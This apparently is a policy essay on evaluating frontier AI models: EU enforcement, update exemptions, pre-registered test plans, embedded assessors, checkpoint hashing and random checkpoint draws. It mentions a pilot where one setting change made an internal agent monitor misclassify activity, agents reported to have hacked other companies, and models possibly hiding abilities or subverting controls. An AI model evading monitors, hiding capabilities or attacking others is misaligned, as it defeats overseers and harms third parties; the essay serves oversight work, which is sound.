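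A cumulative trigger also attaches an unusually heavy burden to the small update that would cross the threshold. A company might hold that update back even if it fixes a security flaw, or try to weaken the model slightly on the benchmarks. Like any trigger based on measured change, it works only for what the developer measures. A fixed time limit, which the Code sets for the most capable models, would help with changes nobody thought to test for. New tools and larger computing budgets could be separate triggers, since a benchmark run with the old settings would not detect their effect.

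### The case for exemptions

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of these risks. At that rate, evaluating monthly updates alone would take a company's evaluators about 240 business days a year, leaving little time for riskier new models.

Outside evaluators are also scarce. The European Commission acknowledges that the field is still developing and that methods may be inconsistent at first. In the family above, evaluating all three models for the four risks that every assessment must cover would take 12 outside evaluations. If Small is exempt for all four risks and Medium for every risk except cyberattacks, the number falls to five, with four for Large and one for Medium. The exemptions would make much better use of specialists' time, provided the benchmarks behind them are sound.

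Speed can also matter for safety. OpenAI could quickly withdraw an overly flattering update to GPT-4o because it had an earlier version to return to. Requiring a full assessment of every change, including corrections, would sometimes keep a faulty model in use for weeks. Regulators could avoid this by always letting developers return to a version that has already been assessed.

These arguments support exempting models from expensive tests, but they are weaker for the exemption from publishing a summary. A page listing the reference model, the benchmarks and both sets of scores would take little time to write and would let outsiders notice when small differences had added up over a chain of comparisons. Allowing comparisons with models that predate the Code is also hard to justify as a way to save effort, because developers may never have done the work those comparisons rely on.

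### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to restrict or recall one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the AI Act. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that rules for high-risk AI systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models. Neither source reports any change to developers' duties to assess these models.

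Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission applies this transition period to a model's whole lifecycle. On a literal reading, it therefore covers an update released in late 2026 if the update builds on the same pre-training run as a model that was on the market before the 2025 cutoff. This gives developers some reason to describe a new release as a continuation of an old model, but only until the transition period ends.

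The AI Office started with limited staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their risk duties. Cornelißen reports more than 30 recipients, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office.

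In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a harder case. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the report said that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act applied. In late November, the Commission was still questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

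The European rules may not cover the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but that could depend on how they define a model. If it came from the same pre-training run as a released model, the Commission's guidelines would treat it as another version of that model, and the duty to assess risks applies throughout a model's life. The guidelines also count some internal use as placing a model on the market, if the use is essential to a product or service for others, but it is unclear whether research use would qualify.

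There is no public decision yet on what makes an update "material" or on whether a company has used the exemption correctly. Cornelißen adds that in September the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Without that information, outsiders can't compare the assessed version with the one on sale.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the office is enforcing rules whose definitions developers partly set themselves. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' safety choices visible without dictating them. For updates, the taxonomy could include how large a gain a company treats as negligible, which version it compares against, and when that version last had a full assessment.

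## Plans fixed in advance and checkpoints chosen by assessors

A public taxonomy would let outsiders see which choices a developer had made, but the developer could still make them after seeing the results. Medical researchers once had the same freedom. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and a dozen other outcomes, and the researchers could decide afterwards which one to treat as the main outcome. If a useless drug is tested on ten independent outcomes, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

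### What registration did for clinical trials

The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the researchers had registered each trial and its main outcome before enrolling patients.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Twelve of the later trials showed a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, and the researchers might have presented some of these as successes if they had not registered their main outcome in advance.

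The comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, because ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over these decades, so new drugs had less benefit to add. But the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and industry funding made no difference to the chance of a positive result, so neither placebo use nor funding explains the difference.

The COMPare project then checked whether researchers kept to what they had registered. It compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registry entries or protocols (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). By the project's count, the articles left out 354 outcomes that the researchers had specified and added 357 new ones without saying so. Only nine trials had no such problems. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters, none of them in the *New England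 Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*.

Registration had made switching visible without ending it, and even then only to people who went through the entries one by one.

A rule that plans must be filed in advance would be easier to get around in AI than in medicine. A heart trial takes years, so nobody can secretly run it first to see the result, but an AI developer can run a benchmark overnight and see the score before filing its plan. The developer would therefore have to file the plan before the model exists, ideally before the main training run, and somebody outside the company would need to check its test logs for runs made before the filing.

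### What a plan for an AI model would contain

A pre-committed assessment plan would state what the developer will test, how, and what each result will mean. The table gives an invented example.

| Item | What the plan might specify |
|---|---|
| Model family | Every model built from one pre-training run, and any student distilled from it |
| Checkpoints | The final weights, plus three that an assessor draws from a complete list |
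| Dates | Automated tests before wide internal use, slower tests before release |
| Tools and budgets | A public reference scaffold and the company's own, with the higher score counting; the token budget doubles until the score rises by less than 2 points |
| Comparisons | Novices with the internet and no AI; also the last fully assessed model |
| Decision rule | Safeguards unless the whole 95% interval for uplift is below 1.5 |
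| Retest triggers | A gain of 4 points over the last assessed version, a new tool, or six months |
| Departures | A dated explanation, the assessor's agreement and both sets of results |

These items depend on each other. For example, a rule for selecting checkpoints does little if the company can move a model out of the family by renaming it.

The decision rule is probably the hardest part of the plan to write, because developers rarely rely on one test and the results can conflict, as they did for Claude Opus 4. A plan could require safeguards if any test result exceeds its threshold. But if a company runs six independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, this rule has a 26% chance of requiring safeguards for a harmless model. Requiring two results above their thresholds would reduce false alarms but miss dangerous models more often. Either rule is defensible if the company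 chooses it before knowing which one would suit it.

The plan should also state the claim each test is meant to support, as OpenAI recommends for evaluation reports. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *Declare and Justify*. They want developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests, for example that they have thought of all the important threats, that a harmless practice task is a good proxy for the real one, and that elicitation was adequate. If a developer can't justify these assumptions, they think regulation should require it to stop development. They also think nobody can currently justify many of them well, so for now the proposal would come close to a ban. In a milder version, the developer would list its assumptions and say what evidence would disprove each one.

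Every plan needs a way to change it. Under a plan fixed in advance, OpenAI could still have dropped its faulty protein-binding test, but it would have had to send the transcripts to an assessor and publish the old scores with its reason for discarding them. The company should also say whether anyone who asked for the change had already seen the scores.

The procedure could let a developer give its model better tools or more attempts than planned without asking, since that is unlikely to hide a danger. The developer would need the assessor's agreement for any change that might lower the score.

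### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders can't tell whether a company followed its plan unless somebody can inspect its records. In September 2026, several developers offered to let outsiders do this, though mostly for reasons other than checking plans. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

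The case for such access is that some problems are hard to see from outside. GovAI describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which would then probably go unmonitored. METR thought that someone without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been unlikely to notice this.

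GovAI sets out seven questions that a company and its assessors have to settle before they start.

| Question | Some of the options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, agents' permissions, model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they get information? | Systems, staff, documents | Access equal to that of employees doing similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
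| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer likes, at intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or material changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
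| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and later also government |

A developer keeps much of its control over timing if it can invite assessors in a quiet month. GovAI also mentions exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. These clauses would create the same problem as clinical trials that go unpublished because researchers dislike the results. If developers insist on them, the assessor should at least be free to announce that the assessment began and that the developer ended it.

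In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and that assessors try to verify or refute them. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four such claims: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls; strong tests find no tendency to subvert them; the model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally; and the developer would notice if the model reasoned about doing so.

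This is close to a plan with a decision rule, because everybody knows beforehand what the assessors are trying to disprove. But much depends on the wording, because one clear case would refute the claim about internal use, while a company could argue for a long time over whether a test was "strong".

### Filing fingerprints

Assessors also need to know which checkpoints exist. A November 2026 proposal by annawang would give them a list, although it mainly aims to delay the internal use of new models, as Amodei's waiting period would.

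The list would consist of hashes, which are short strings, often 64 characters, that a standard algorithm computes from a file. The same weights always produce the same hash, and changing one weight produces a completely different hash. Nobody can recover the weights from a hash, so an auditor can keep thousands of hashes without exposing the weights to theft.

While training a model, the company regularly saves checkpoints and sends the auditor a hash of each one. This starts a waiting period during which staff can use that checkpoint only for safety testing. If a dispute arises later, an inspector computes the hash of the model in use and looks it up in the auditor's list. A match shows that the company submitted the hash of exactly those weights, and when.

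The rule would cover a whole model family once any of its checkpoints, even one from early in training, was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Models below a fixed level of capability would be exempt.

annawang would let training continue during the wait, partly out of concern that developers would otherwise pull out fewer checkpoints for testing. If a 10-day wait did block training, filing 20 checkpoints would hold it up for 200 days and filing two for only 20. This would be a clear case of displaced latitude, since companies would change how they selected checkpoints because the rule had made each one expensive. Letting training continue removes most of the incentive. A fixed schedule, such as one checkpoint for every 5% of the planned training compute, would deal with most of the rest.

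A hash contains no information about what a model can do. Any change to the model alters the hash completely, so an auditor can't use it to tell a trivial edit from a month of further training. The list also can't reveal a checkpoint that the company never filed. To find one, somebody would have to compare the list with the company's storage and usage records, which an embedded assessor could do.

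Companies could file a hash of the assessment plan in the same way. They could then keep sensitive details of a weapons test private and still prove later that they hadn't rewritten the plan.

### Who draws the checkpoints

Suppose a company files 20 checkpoints from a training run, two of them have a dangerous ability, and an assessor has time to test three thoroughly. If the assessor picks the three at random, the chance of missing both dangerous checkpoints is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18, or about 72%, so the assessor finds at least one about 28% of the time.

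| Checkpoints drawn, out of 20 | 1 has the ability | 2 have it | 5 have it | 10 have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 15% | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| 5 | 25% | 45% | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 50% | 76% | 98% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the test always detects the ability. If it misses the ability three times in ten, the chance of finding it falls from 28% to 20%. Even with a perfect test, an assessor who wanted to be 95% sure of finding at least one of the two would have to test 16 checkpoints.

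A small random draw is thus a poor way to find a rare ability. It is still much better than letting the developer choose if the developer knows which two checkpoints to avoid, because the developer can then reduce the chance of finding the ability to zero.

An assessor who chooses checkpoints deliberately can usually do better than one who picks at random. Abilities tend to grow during training, so the dangerous checkpoints will often be the last two, and testing the final one would be enough. Testing only the final checkpoint fails if a late round of training teaches the model to hide the ability, which might then be easiest to see halfway through. Deliberate choices are also easier to predict than random ones. A company that knows assessors always ask for the last three checkpoints can take special care with those.

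The assessor could combine the two methods by running a quick automated test on all 20 checkpoints, choosing the two that score highest and drawing the third at random. If the top two include at least one dangerous checkpoint 80% of the time, the assessor will find one about 82% of the time with all three. The random draw adds only about 2 percentage points, but it is the only one of the three selections the company can't prepare for.

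Random draws are more useful for checking results the developer has already reported. Suppose the developer tests all 20 checkpoints and misreports two of the results. An assessor who repeats three of the tests, chosen at random, has a 28% chance of catching at least one misreported result. If the same thing happened with five models in a row, that chance would rise to 81%. In-use checks deter car manufacturers in much the same way, without anyone retesting every car.

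This works only if the company closes the list before the draw. The two sides could then base the draw on a number that neither controls, such as the result of a public lottery held the next day.

### Disclosure and levels of access

Some reformers ask only that developers describe their tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, covers much of what a plan would contain. Under it, developers report the exact version they tested, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation, the number of runs and the uncertainty. They also report what result would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this in advance, how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and any notable disagreement. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, they show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include the body's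 statement in the report.

STREAM's approach takes less work than registering a plan, and it lets developers change their methods whenever they learn something. But STREAM covers only the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. A company can choose an easy comparison after seeing the scores, say truthfully that it registered nothing, and still satisfy the standard. Readers of the report may not learn what else the company tried. A registered plan would at least give them something to compare the report with.

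How much an assessor can verify also depends on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the assessor sends prompts and reads the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
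| AL2 | Grey-box: some view of the model's internal calculations | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues believe that these levels match the EU Code's three standards for appropriate access, which the Code calls "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. At AL1, an assessor generally has to take the company's word for which checkpoint it is testing. With full access to the weights, the assessor can verify the checkpoint by computing its hash, and can remove the model's refusals itself instead of relying on a version the company prepared.

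Time matters as much as technical access, and assessors often get little of it. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that substantially new systems often need at least 20 business days, the same figure as the EU Code. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* found that METR's access to GPT-5 roughly met this minimum, since it began four weeks before release.

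### Objections

Developers worry about leaks. An assessor with grey-box access may work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, and an assessor who works for several companies could accidentally pass on know-how. GovAI argues that working on the company's premises is safer than remote access, because thieves can steal login details. It suggests company-owned devices, activity logs and a waiting period before an assessor can join a competitor. With strict enough terms, assessors might be less risky than the company's own engineers, who may be able to join a rival without waiting.

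The demand on assessors' time is harder to avoid. Few organisations are qualified for this work, and people who spend months inside one company can't test another company's models. If a thorough test takes a team two weeks, testing three checkpoints takes six. GovAI also points out that companies that agree to voluntary assessments face legal and reputational risk, while those that refuse do not. This gives developers a reason to decline or to offer less access, so the choice to take part still matters.

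Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It is easier to write rules about financial ties than about friendships. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and Apollo Research recuses staff with a financial interest.

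I think Gyges' point about authority is the most serious of these. An assessor that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to write a mild one, even if its staff are honest. A legal right of access would help, and Amodei includes embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation.

Plans also go out of date. One written a year before GPT-6 Astra might have named the two cyber tests that OpenAI has since retired. A plan could partly avoid this by describing how to select a test, for example "the hardest available cyber range that our last model failed to complete". It could also expire with each model family, so the developer writes a new one before the next large training run.

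An assessor who chooses the checkpoints, approves departures from the plan and interprets the results takes over much of the developer's discretion. Assessors have interests too, and may want to keep their access, find something striking or sell their own tools. Giving them these choices is still an improvement if they care less than the developer about whether the model passes. But assessors should file their own plans, and a company could use two assessors for the most important decisions.

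### What companies have tried so far

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

A developer can still remove evidence from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose this. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust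 METR's reading of unclear results instead of Anthropic's.

OpenAI set out its own terms in September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they included time to fix problems before assessors publish them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert controls. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly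 for OpenAI's researchers.

METR's part comes closest to letting an assessor choose checkpoints. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within that run. Its access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints", which could mean choosing among them or only running the ones OpenAI provides.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Other safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

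Most of this work concerns alignment and monitoring. Little of it covers the biology and cyber tests, for which developers still choose the tools, the budgets and the human comparison. There is also no public sign that any developer has filed a full plan, or a checkpoint's hash, before testing.

GovAI notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the law. If a developer put its assessment plan in that framework, the auditor might have to check whether the developer had followed the plan.
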